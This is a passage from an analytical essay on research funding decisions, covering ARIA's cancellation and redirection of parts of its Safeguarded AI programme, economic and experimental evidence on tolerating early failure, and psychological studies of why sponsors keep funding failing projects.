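ARIA released the money by area and by phase. ARIA (2024) put £3.5 million into a first call for theory, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) lists a further £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers. For applications, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) counts nine teams in the first phase, and ARIA planned to narrow the field to two to four areas in July 2026. Each new call or phase served as a stage gate because ARIA could change or skip the next one.

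The gate for machine learning was the most elaborate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued that April, offered £1 million in total to up to five teams. Each would have one or two full-time staff and three and a half months to write a full proposal. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget. Teams that had won nothing in the first phase could still compete for the £18 million.

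The proposal had to be 30–50 pages long. Applicants had to show at least £3.6 million in outside commitments, conditional on ARIA's grant, and explain who would sit on the board, how they would protect their results from theft and how they would decide what to publish. ARIA asked for all this because a method for building AI that provably meets any specification would also work for someone with a harmful specification.

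ARIA reserved the right to fund no teams if it had confidence in none of them. This was an explicit way to stop, but it depended on the quality of the applicants and didn't cover a strong team whose work nobody needed any more.

Another part of the call came close to covering that case. ARIA asked applicants to propose a metric for each technical objective, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it, and forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work. So ARIA had recognised that outsiders might do part of the job, but the call set no level of outside progress at which the grant would become pointless.

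### "What if we just stop it right now?"

Dalrymple described the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found the same in its tests. He was responding to a run of four or five models, and he now expected that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would arrive "soon by default".

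Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that they would more likely than not select nobody for the second phase. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that they could abandon the selection so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They then called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who also agreed. The April timetable set the deadline for 1 October. If ARIA kept to it, the decision was about two months old when the interview appeared.

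Staging kept the cost of stopping low for ARIA, which had committed at most £1 million of the £19 million set aside for this area. Stopping was probably also easier because the person who proposed it had not written the plan, and sponsors easily become attached to what they chose.

The £18 million stayed inside the programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that it went to tooling, to broaden the work and speed it up. Dalrymple wanted tools that could check software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical control systems.

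ARIA moved the money from a substitute for frontier AI to a complement. As general models improve, a special team to train models to find proofs becomes less necessary, but a good language for stating proofs and a reliable program for checking them become more useful, because there is more to check. Dalrymple expected AI companies to train new models on the tools as well, because it is much harder to get a wrong answer past a proof checker than past a set of test cases.

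### When somebody else will get there first

The stopping rule given earlier, p·λ·V > c, can accommodate this kind of decision with one change. V was the value of a breakthrough, but a funder should count only the difference its own money makes. Suppose a capability is worth v per year once it exists, and outsiders will produce it at a random time, at a yearly rate μ. A breakthrough today then gives the world an average head start of 1/μ years, worth v/μ, and the rule becomes

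continue while p·λ·v/μ > c

If the agenda has an even chance of being viable (p = 0.5), an average wait of two years if it is (λ = 0.5), a yearly value of 4 and a yearly cost of 1, the left-hand side is 1/μ. Funding then returns five times its cost if outsiders would need five years on average, breaks even if they would need one year, and returns half its cost if they would need six months.

The team and the idea are the same in all three cases. A long period without results lowers p, whereas outside progress raises μ and may leave p unchanged. In ARIA's case p may even have risen, since better general models make it more likely that a gatekeeper could work. A funder that stops because of outside progress, like one that stops at a deadline, has no new evidence against the agenda. ARIA was fairly careful about this and said that its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed.

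The argument depends on outsiders producing a real substitute, and the evidence for this is good for proofs about ordinary software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter inviting applications, describes a team that used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to translate the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. She also cites a 2025 test of off-the-shelf models on more than 12,000 specifications in three proof languages. The models produced verified code for 82% of the specifications in their best language and 27% in their worst.

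These results concern only part of the work the £18 million was meant to fund. The machine learning team would also have built models of physical systems and trained controllers for them. In the revised thesis, Ammann still thinks it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes training AI to produce certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are much easier to check than to find.

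ARIA also wanted the grant to create an organisation with a public-interest board and first-class security to hold these capabilities. General progress in AI does not supply one, and companies that develop the same capabilities by default will do so under whatever governance they already have. The tooling area includes research on how institutions could oversee such technology, but that is much less than founding one. In the interview, Dalrymple justifies the cancellation by the capabilities alone, which seems to be the weakest point in the case for it.

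### The applications area and its falsified hypothesis

ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications too. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. Frontier AI had since advanced so quickly that it falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can be used for harm as well as good. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model, a power company that puts its own AI behind a gatekeeper does little to protect the public from other people's AI. ARIA therefore shifted its attention to making software harder to attack.

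This hypothesis was a premise of the plan, but it was not among the three claims that Dalrymple set out to challenge in 2024. He gave no date or level of capability at which it would count as false, and a claim that something "might not" happen is hard to refute anyway. ARIA noticed that the premise had failed, but it had not set in advance the kind of test that "falsifying" suggests.

The case for applications rested only partly on the premise. A hospital supplier or grid operator could still benefit from an AI with quantitative guarantees, whatever models are freely available elsewhere. ARIA still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among the fields where it might demonstrate its tools. The cancellation therefore seems to reflect a judgement that cybersecurity had become more urgent, rather than a finding that the original applications were no longer useful.

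ARIA let every running project continue to its scheduled end and said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. For teams that had expected to compete for a second phase, this was a much gentler stop than the one in machine learning. One funded group, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Vilkinsons (2026), the company's chief executive, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that HASH now leads the programme's research on how people and AI should work together on formal models.

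### Would a written criterion have worked sooner?

ARIA could have written a kill criterion into the April 2025 call, such as a promise to cancel the grant if, before the award, an off-the-shelf model achieved half the improvement that the £18 million was supposed to buy. Staff could have checked for this after every major model release and again before the second phase opened on 25 June. DARPA uses the same idea in MATHBAC, where a "living metric" compares each team with the best rival system at the time.

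Dalrymple's surprise had built up over a year, so some of the evidence must have existed by June. A criterion of this kind might well have spared applicants the summer's work. It would also have worked even though his forecasts were too low, because it depends on measured capability rather than expectations. But two unexpectedly good models can look like luck, and a cautious threshold might not have been reached until the autumn. ARIA also had no agreed metrics in April because it had left applicants to propose them. It could fairly easily have chosen a benchmark for finding proofs, but not one for modelling an unfamiliar physical system.

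A simpler safeguard would have been to list the plan's premises and set a date for checking each one. The open questions Dalrymple listed in 2024 were how to start each part of the work quickly, how the teams should agree on what they needed from one another, and whether Britain could attract strong enough people for the machine learning area. He did not ask whether general models might make that area unnecessary, although the whole plan depended on such models being good enough to build on.

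However, his account suggests that he carried on more because he did not realise he could stop than because he lacked evidence. He already thought that an empty selection was the most likely outcome. A written criterion would have helped mainly by making cancellation an ordinary option that anyone on the team could raise, instead of one that depended on a chance remark to a senior colleague.

By cancelling the selection, ARIA gave the applicants the actual reason nobody was chosen. If Dalrymple had completed it and chosen nobody, they would reasonably have taken the result as a judgment of their proposals.

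### What the applicants lost

ARIA paid the first-phase teams for their time. With one or two full-time staff each for three and a half months, five teams would have done 17 to 35 person-months of work. Anyone who entered without first-phase money was unpaid. Every applicant also had to find outside funders willing to commit at least £3.6 million, and those funders spent time on a grant that ARIA never awarded.

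Cancelling just before the deadline spared applicants the interviews and the wait but little else, since a team that intended to apply had probably written most of its proposal by then. Applicants lost more by not knowing their odds. Suppose there was a 40% chance that ARIA would fund anyone, and five equally good teams applied. Each then had an 8% chance of winning. Some would surely have spent the summer differently if ARIA had told them this in June. Teams that went through this process may hesitate to answer ARIA's next call.

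A funder can reduce the damage by telling applicants as soon as it doubts that it will make an award, paying something to those who have already done the work, and helping them reuse that work. ARIA's call allowed applicants to publish their answers on governance and let the agency share the general ideas with other teams. Those answers could still be useful to somebody founding a secure AI laboratory, though they would have been much more useful with the £18 million in funding.

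### The same programme with another goal

During the changes, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. She had helped run Safeguarded AI since before it began, so the programme kept most of the knowledge that DARPA risks losing when a manager leaves. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

Ammann gives two reasons for the new thesis: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by giving AI agents the means to produce software and designs with machine-checked proofs. She also renumbered the technical areas, giving applications the number that machine learning used to have. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists the old machine learning area as "cancelled" and the old applications area as "repurposed".

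Both words are accurate, but each describes only part of what happened to the agenda. ARIA kept most of the methods and gave up the goal. The theorists still want a single mathematical language for systems that mix continuous motion, discrete steps and several kinds of uncertainty, and Ammann describes it in nearly the same terms as Dalrymple did. A mathematician with a tooling contract might hardly have noticed the change, but someone who had supported the programme because it might lead to a worldwide agreement on frontier AI would be right to say that ARIA had stopped funding work towards one.

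By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on the learning-theoretic agenda. It gives no reasons, and a grant that reached its planned end could also be marked closed.

A newsletter on similar ideas, *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI), changed course at about the same time and became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still liked the original idea but found it "very scifi", and preferred easier, less controversial work on AI security. This reason differs from ARIA's and suggests that doubts about the gatekeeper vision did not all come from the speed of AI progress.

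Redirecting a programme preserves contracts and working relationships that would take a year or more to rebuild. The danger is that a programme free to change its goal can never fail. ARIA limited that danger by keeping the end date and the £59 million budget. But tooling never had to compete for the £18 million with ideas from outside the programme. In the interview, Dalrymple compares tooling only with the machine learning team, not with anything else ARIA could have funded. If ARIA had closed the area and returned the money to its general budget, somebody would have had to compare tooling with those alternatives.

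The new work began with ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects issued on 20 May. It builds on HACMS, a DARPA programme that produced flight-control software expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. The obstacle has always been the labour required. Proving seL4, the core of a small operating system, correct took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA wants to know how far AI can raise that rate on software that people use.

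Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent group attacks it for a week. In the last week, the team studies the results and agrees on a new target with ARIA. Eight weeks is reasonable here because a team can choose a target to fit the time, and ARIA can raise its ambitions whenever AI improves. It would be far too short for the kind of theory that DARPA's critics wanted to protect from 18-month reviews. A team that falls short can move on to a new target, so the attackers' reports matter as a record of what it failed to secure.

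By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight of these projects with £22 million. It still accepts proposals of up to five pages and reviews them in quarterly batches. It warns applicants that it may make no awards in a given round.

The tooling area has less protection against another surprise, because ARIA had committed all of the area's money by May 2026 and no large funding decision remains at which to reconsider it. Ammann's open questions include whether AI models will stay steerable until 2030 and whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027. She does not ask whether AI companies, or the agents they sell, might build comparable tools first, the possibility that ended the machine learning area.

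## When tolerance for early failure produces better research

DARPA's critics complained in 2005 that frequent reviews discourage ambitious research. Much of the evidence on whether they were right comes from biomedicine, where two large American funders support similar scientists on very different terms.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, usually funds specific projects. Its standard grant lasts three to five years, after which a scientist who wants to continue must apply for renewal. A panel scores the application against others, and the funding ends if the score is too low. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints scientists and lets them change direction. It reviews them after five years, and the first review is fairly lenient. Scientists it drops receive about two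 more years of declining support, so in effect the institute promises an exit grant at the start.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who worked in similar fields and had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used each scientist's record to estimate the chance of a Hughes appointment, and gave more weight to prizewinners with a higher estimated chance. They then compared how the two groups' output changed over time, so that any constant difference in ability would cancel out.

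By this estimate, a Hughes appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. Hughes investigators also moved into new lines of research more than the prizewinners did.

Azoulay and colleagues took the extra flops as a sign that Hughes investigators were making riskier bets and were not simply better scientists. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if total output rises by 39% and flops rise by 35%, flops make up about the same share of papers as before. The share of top papers rose by about 40%, which is consistent with bolder research but also with talented people having more money. The change of topics is better evidence of exploration.

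Selection could explain part of the effect. The Hughes judges may know about a scientist's promising unpublished result, and a scientist with such a result is more likely to win an appointment and to publish a famous paper soon afterwards. Weighting by past publications can't remove that bias. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, an essay on science funding, makes a similar criticism of such comparisons, and adds that funding people and funding them for longer are separate policies. Hughes investigators received generous money, prestige, freedom and a lenient first review together, and the study measures their combined effect. Even if half the effect on top papers came from selection, the rest would still be large, but a funder couldn't tell how much of it came from the lenient review.

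### Newer evidence on renewals and grant length

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied how NIH decides which grants to renew. They measured a grant's riskiness in four ways: whether its results were extreme, whether they disrupted earlier work, how far the scientist had moved from previous topics, and how much the work stood out from the rest of the field. After allowing for differences between investigators, institutions and grants, they found that NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates on all four measures, and that the penalty was larger for new investigators.

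A panel may be right to refuse more money to a risky project that has failed, so a lower renewal rate for such projects does not by itself prove bad judgement. But scientists who expect to lose funding after a failure have a reason to choose safer projects, and that reason is strongest for new investigators, whom a refusal would hurt most.

Averaging reviewers' scores adds to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies typically rank proposals by a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 9 and 1. The first ranks higher, although two of the three reviewers strongly prefer the second. A minority agenda will often have scores like the second proposal's, so a stage gate that averages scores is biased against it before any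 results arrive.

Longer grants alone may not help much. In a recent experiment with hypothetical grants of random size and length, longer terms made tenured professors slightly more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. Respondents valued a 1% larger grant nearly four times as much as a 1% longer one. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 78% of respondents said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Both results rely on what scientists say they would do, but together they suggest that the conditions attached to a grant matter more than its length.

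### Manso's model of exploration

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, explains how lenient terms could lead to better work. In his model, a researcher works for two rounds, and each round ends in success or failure. In each round she can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing useful. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and the new one is equally likely to never work or to succeed 80% of the time. The new method then has a 40% chance of succeeding on the first try.

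If she tries the new method and it works, she knows that it is the good kind and keeps using it. If it fails, she goes back to the familiar one. Her expected number of successes is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02, against 1.00 if she plays safe twice. In general, let r be the success rate of the familiar method, q the new method's chance on the first try and s its chance on the second try after a success. Exploring is worthwhile when

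q > r / (1 + s − r)

which here means a first-round chance above 0.385. The new method is a worse bet in round one and still the better plan over both rounds.

The funder sees the results but not which method produced them. If it rewards success in the first round, the researcher will use the familiar method, which has a 50% chance of success, rather than the new one, which has a 40% chance. In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first round and pays for success in the second, so a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

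Sometimes the contract even pays for early failure, depending on whether early failure or later success is the better sign that the researcher explored. In the example, a first-round failure is 1.2 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one (0.6 against 0.5), while two successes in a row are 1.28 times as likely (0.32 against 0.25), so the funder does better to reward the two successes. For riskier methods, early failure is the better sign. The funder may then have to pay for it and add a larger reward for later success, because without the larger reward the researcher could collect the first payment by doing nothing.

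Two further results bear on stage gates. The researcher needs prompt feedback, because she can't abandon a bad method until she knows it has failed. She also needs the funder to commit to the second round, even if it would later prefer to stop after the first. Separate one-round contracts cost more, and in some cases can't get her to explore at all. An early review can therefore be very useful if it informs the researcher without threatening her funding. But a DARPA programme manager who will leave in three years can't personally guarantee her funding in year five.

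Such promises are also hard to believe. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches to test new services and gave the team a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the team's tests failed. Its leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

In Manso's model, the threat of stopping funding discourages both idleness and exploration, so whether it helps overall depends on whether idleness or overly cautious research is the bigger danger. Bergemann and Hege argue instead for a fixed end date because the project leader in their model may waste the money but has no safe alternative project to retreat to. Funders should therefore lean towards Manso's advice if they mostly fear overly cautious research, and towards Bergemann and Hege's if they mostly fear wasted money.

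### The lemonade experiment

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas on people running a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each participant chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonable recipe for the business district and admitted to never having tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

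Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to five sets of terms. The exploration contract paid half the profits from the last ten rounds and nothing for the first ten. Two other groups had the same contract, except that participants who earned less than 800 francs (the experiment's currency) in the first ten rounds could not continue. Those participants would receive 250 francs in one group and nothing in the other.

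| Terms | People | First-half choices away from the business district | At the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration contract with threat | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Threat with exit payment | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The threat of termination removed almost all the benefit of the exploration contract. Only 18% of that group missed the threshold, so the threat worked mainly by changing people's behaviour beforehand. Several participants said afterwards that the threat had left them no room to explore.

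The evidence for the exit payment is weaker. The last-round figures leave out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared locations after ten rounds, the exit payment's advantage over the threat alone could easily have been chance. Its effect on exploration in the first half, measured across all participants, was only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The payment was also modest. A person earning 140 francs a round, the average at the end of the exploration contract, would have taken home 700 francs for the second half.

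People on the fixed wage faced no penalty for failure, yet they did worse than those on the exploration contract. They spent less time on each decision and kept poorer records, so they learned less from what they tried. In Manso's terms, they had tolerance for failure but no reward for later success.

Ederer and Manso explain in a footnote that they chose the 800-franc threshold so that participants could reach it without exploring, which made the business district the safe choice. A threshold that people could reach only by finding the school might have encouraged exploration, but they did not test one. A foundation that requires two papers a year from a theory group has set the first kind of threshold, because the group can probably write two papers about something easier. If the foundation instead asks for a definition that handles a case where every existing definition fails, familiar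 work won't be enough.

Exploration also needs a reasonable chance of paying off. In a second experiment, 30 people prospected for gold on one of two mountains. The first paid out half the time, and the second either always paid or never did. When the second had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 people tried it first under the exploration contract, compared with 9 under ordinary profit-sharing, and the employer earned more under the exploration contract. When the chance was 5%, the employer's expected profit was 75.5 with ordinary profit-sharing and 59.5 with the exploration contract.

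### A funder who cannot stop

In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) study which projects get funded in the first place when investors choose one general policy and apply it to everything they back. An investor known for sticking with struggling companies attracts founders, but has to recover the cost of supporting the failures by demanding a larger share of the successes. Some projects can't get started on those terms. An investor who is quick to stop can fund them because the first stage risks only a small part of the money.

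Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental if its first stage reveals more about its eventual value. A project with a tiny chance of success is risky, but it is barely experimental if the first stage leaves everybody as uncertain as before. The more the first stage reveals, the more valuable it is to be able to stop, so the most experimental projects may find money only from investors who are willing to abandon them. If founders dislike failure enough, all investors may choose to tolerate early failure, and then nobody funds these projects.

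In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured venture capitalists' tolerance by how willing they were to keep investing in underperforming companies. They found that companies with tolerant backers were more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because their sample includes only companies that reached the stock market, not the projects that tolerant investors refused to start. Tolerance could help the companies that receive money and still reduce the number of radical ones that do.

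An example shows how much the ability to stop can be worth. A project costs 1 for the first stage and 9 for the second, and has a 10% chance of paying 60. A funder who commits to both stages pays 10 for an expected return of 6, so the project is worth −4 and a sensible funder refuses it. Now suppose that the first stage ends with a test. Twenty per cent of projects pass, including every one that would succeed. Half of those that pass will then pay 60, and the project is worth

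−1 + 0.20 × (0.5 × 60 − 9) = +3.2

If the test fails half of the future successes but still passes 20% of projects, the chance of success after a pass falls to 25% and the value to +0.2. The table gives the totals for a hundred projects and also includes a test that passes projects at random.

| Funder's policy | Reach second stage | Succeed | Total cost | Total return | Net value per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
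| Fund both stages of every project | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 600 | −4 |
| Test passes all future successes | 20 | 10 | 280 | 600 | +3.2 |
| Test passes half of them | 20 | 5 | 280 | 300 | +0.2 |
| Test passes projects at random | 20 | 2 | 280 | 120 | −1.6 |

A gate's value depends on how well its test can detect future successes. With these costs and a 20% pass rate, the test must pass at least 47% of them for the project to be worth starting.

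A promise of full funding might make researchers bolder and raise the chance of success above 10%. In the example, the chance would have to reach 17% for full funding to break even, and more than double to 22% for it to match the good test. Nothing in the Hughes comparison shows that tolerance alone has an effect that large. But the threat of a gate can do as much damage as a bad test. If it pushes researchers towards safer work and halves the chance of success to 5%, the project is worth only +0.2, even with a test that detects every future success.

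A charitable foundation doesn't demand a share of the profits, so it can tolerate early failure without charging founders for it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf observe that universities and government laboratories finance much radical research partly because they don't need a financial return. But a foundation still has a budget. With 1,000 to spend, it could fund both stages of 100 projects and expect ten successes, or start about 357, stop those that fail the good test, and expect 36. This advantage depends on finding 357 projects worth starting. In a minority agenda with three or four capable groups, the money saved by stopping one of them will probably have to go to a different kind of work.

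### How far this carries over to alignment theory

Hughes chose people with excellent records in biomedical science, where researchers largely agree on what counts as a good experiment. The funder of a pre-paradigmatic agenda may have neither advantage. Leniency towards a proven biologist is fairly safe, but an untested theory may have only a small chance of success. The Hughes result is therefore better evidence for trusting exceptional researchers in an established science than for patience with any unusual idea.

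Later success is also harder to reward. The lemonade sellers learned their profits after every round, and biologists can count citations within a few years. If hardly anyone can tell whether a theory of agents has succeeded, the funder can't credibly promise to reward success, and its tolerance starts to resemble the fixed wage. This may matter less for researchers who badly want the answer. Among the people on a fixed wage, 65% of those who kept careful records ended up at the school, compared with 47% of the others, though the group was small enough that the gap could be chance.

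Hughes investigators also tend to have more job security than staff at a small alignment non-profit. Their universities will usually still employ them if the institute drops them, while non-profit staff may lose their jobs with the grant. In the experiment with hypothetical grants, only tenured professors responded to longer terms by taking more risk. A guaranteed exit grant might therefore encourage more risk-taking among non-profit staff than two extra years of funding, because it would give them something like the security a university provides. No study cited here has tested this on alignment researchers.

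The papers on both sides agree more about slow theory than they first seem to. If two years of work would reveal little about whether a theory is viable, the project is not very experimental in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sense. The option to stop after two years is then worth little, so a funder gives up little by promising not to use it, but the agenda has to be worth its full cost from the beginning. The project in the example, at −4, is not. A funder in that position should decline at the start or look for a more informative first stage, such as a proof of the case that the researchers consider most likely to break the theory.

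## Why sponsors keep funding what they chose

The option to stop a project has value only if the person who holds it will use it. The examples so far assume that funders end projects that fail their tests. In practice, the decision often belongs to the sponsor who originally argued for the agenda, and such people tend to put more resources into a failing course of action because they chose it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment and have studied its causes for half a century.

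### Responsibility for a failing investment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling income. Half chose which of two product divisions would receive $10 million for development. The others read that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. They then decided how to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

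Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the division chosen earlier received between $8 million and $9.5 million, so students gave extra money only when they had made the earlier choice themselves and it had failed. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because the first investment no longer looks like a mistake if the second pays off.

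Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the same story to a sample 50% larger than Staw's. Responsibility made no detectable difference among the 365 people they analysed, and participants gave more to the earlier choice when it had succeeded than when it had failed. However, they did not ask participants who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, as Staw had asked his students to do. This omission could matter if self-justification causes the effect, and a sponsor who has defended an agenda in a written recommendation is closer to Staw's version.

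Other recent tests slightly favour Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the stricter methods of experimental economics and found that participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. The effect is probably real but smaller and less dependable than it appeared in the 1976 figures.

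### Theatre tickets and a nearly finished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of money already spent rather than of who had spent it. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University theatre were randomly charged $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. The analysis excluded six people who had come as couples. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not reliably differ.

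Everyone had asked for a ticket before hearing about a discount, so keener theatregoers had not selected themselves into the full-price group. But the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference was statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in only one direction, and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one.

Their other well-known test is closer to a funder's problem. Students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper to run. The students had to decide whether to spend the last $1 million of the company's research money on finishing their plane. Other students read versions in which the company had not yet started the project, or in which a company called Acme faced the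 decision.

| Version | Would invest | Would not | Share investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are president, plane 90% finished | 41 | 7 | 85% |
| You are president, $1 million plane not begun | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| You are president, $10 million plane not begun | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Acme, plane 90% finished | 37 | 21 | 64% |
| Acme, $1 million plane not begun | 2 | 35 | 5% |

These gaps are very large, but sunk cost may not explain all of them. In the first version, spending $1 million finishes a $10 million plane. In the second, $1 million buys only a $1 million plane, and in the third, a $10 million plane costs the full $10 million. A student who considered only future costs and benefits could therefore reasonably prefer to finish the plane. That argument is weak because the rival's product is better, but it may still deserve some consideration.

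When Arkes and Blumer asked a further group to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, their average estimate was 41 out of 100 for the nearly finished plane and 34 for the one not begun. A sponsor who makes this error can follow the stopping rule exactly and still stop late, because the belief she puts into it is too high. But in the example where funding should end after about seven years (λ = 0.25), inflating the belief by that proportion would delay the end by only about nine months. Excess optimism of this size can't by itself explain why a sponsor would continue for another decade.

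### What executives do with real money

Students deciding about imaginary planes have nothing to lose, but *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) measures the effect of sunk cost in American companies that bought other companies with their own shares. In many such deals, the two sides fix the number of shares when they sign, so the price in dollars depends on the stock market until the deal closes. Suppose a buyer promises one million shares worth $100 each, and a general rise in the market lifts them to $108.50 before closing. The buyer has paid $108.5 million instead of $100 million for the same business, and the difference has nothing to do with how good the business is.

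A market rise of 8.5 percentage points, the gap between a low and a high market movement in the sample, reduced by 8–9% the rate at which buyers later sold the business. Guenzel found no such effect from market movements that had not changed the price, including those in deals with a fixed dollar value. This is much better evidence than the theatre tickets because experienced executives were making large decisions.

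The effect shrank by 30–50% after the chief executive who had made the acquisition left, so at least half of it remained under a successor who hadn't made the original decision. It was also weaker in companies that were short of money. A well-endowed foundation is under less financial pressure, so it may need a formal rule more than a poorer foundation does.

When a borrower stops paying, a bank faces a decision even closer to that of a funder with a stalled agenda. It can wait for a recovery, set money aside for the expected loss or write the loan off. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that turnover among senior managers predicted both larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs, as the responsibility hypothesis implies.

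But newcomers have their own reasons to act quickly. Investors tend to blame losses recorded in a new executive's first year on her predecessor, and a low starting point makes later years look better. So a rise in write-offs after a manager leaves doesn't prove that the manager was wrong to wait. Similarly, a new sponsor who closes an unusual agenda can spend its budget on her own ideas.

### Self-justification, reputation and loyalty

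*Cleaning up the big muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of what drives escalation. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* draws on it to argue that escalation is several behaviours with different causes, some of them fairly rational. These causes include protecting one's image, conflicts of interest between decision-makers and the people they act for, and a lack of information or alternatives. At least three causes are worth separating in a sponsor because they call for different remedies.

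Self-justification happens even when nobody is watching. The sponsor doesn't want to conclude that she chose badly, so she looks for reasons to think the agenda is about to succeed.

A sponsor may keep funding an agenda to protect her reputation. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) followed nearly 1,500 corporate bankers between 1994 and 2014 and found that bankers were more likely to leave their bank after a default, bankruptcy or rating downgrade among their loans. Anyone who expects such a penalty has a reason to postpone bad news, even if she privately accepts it. The risk to reputation is especially high for the sponsor of a minority agenda because her colleagues doubted it from the start. But a sponsor who is tired of defending an unpopular idea might also close it early to rejoin the majority. Guenzel found no sign that younger executives, who had more of their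 careers ahead of them, drove his result, which suggests that reputation was not its main cause.

A sponsor's loyalty to researchers has little to do with whether their idea was good. Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier (2023) studied layoffs at public companies and found that chief executives became more reluctant to dismiss people as the executives formed more connections inside the firm. They were most reluctant to dismiss employees who were socially or geographically close to them, and to make layoffs during recessions and the holiday season. New chief executives made more layoffs, which increased shareholder value. A sponsor who has worked with the same four researchers for six years is in a similar position, particularly if her grant pays all their salaries. She may renew the grant even if she agrees that the agenda has failed.

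An exit grant gives researchers time to find other work, which directly addresses the concern of a sponsor who keeps funding them out of loyalty. It does much less to sway a sponsor who still believes she was right about the agenda.

A simpler explanation is that sponsors keep funding an agenda because they like it. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had chosen a course favoured it more strongly than people who had not. Responsibility for the choice had no further effect on reinvestment once the analysis accounted for this preference. People who preferred the same course but had not chosen it reinvested about as much as those who had.

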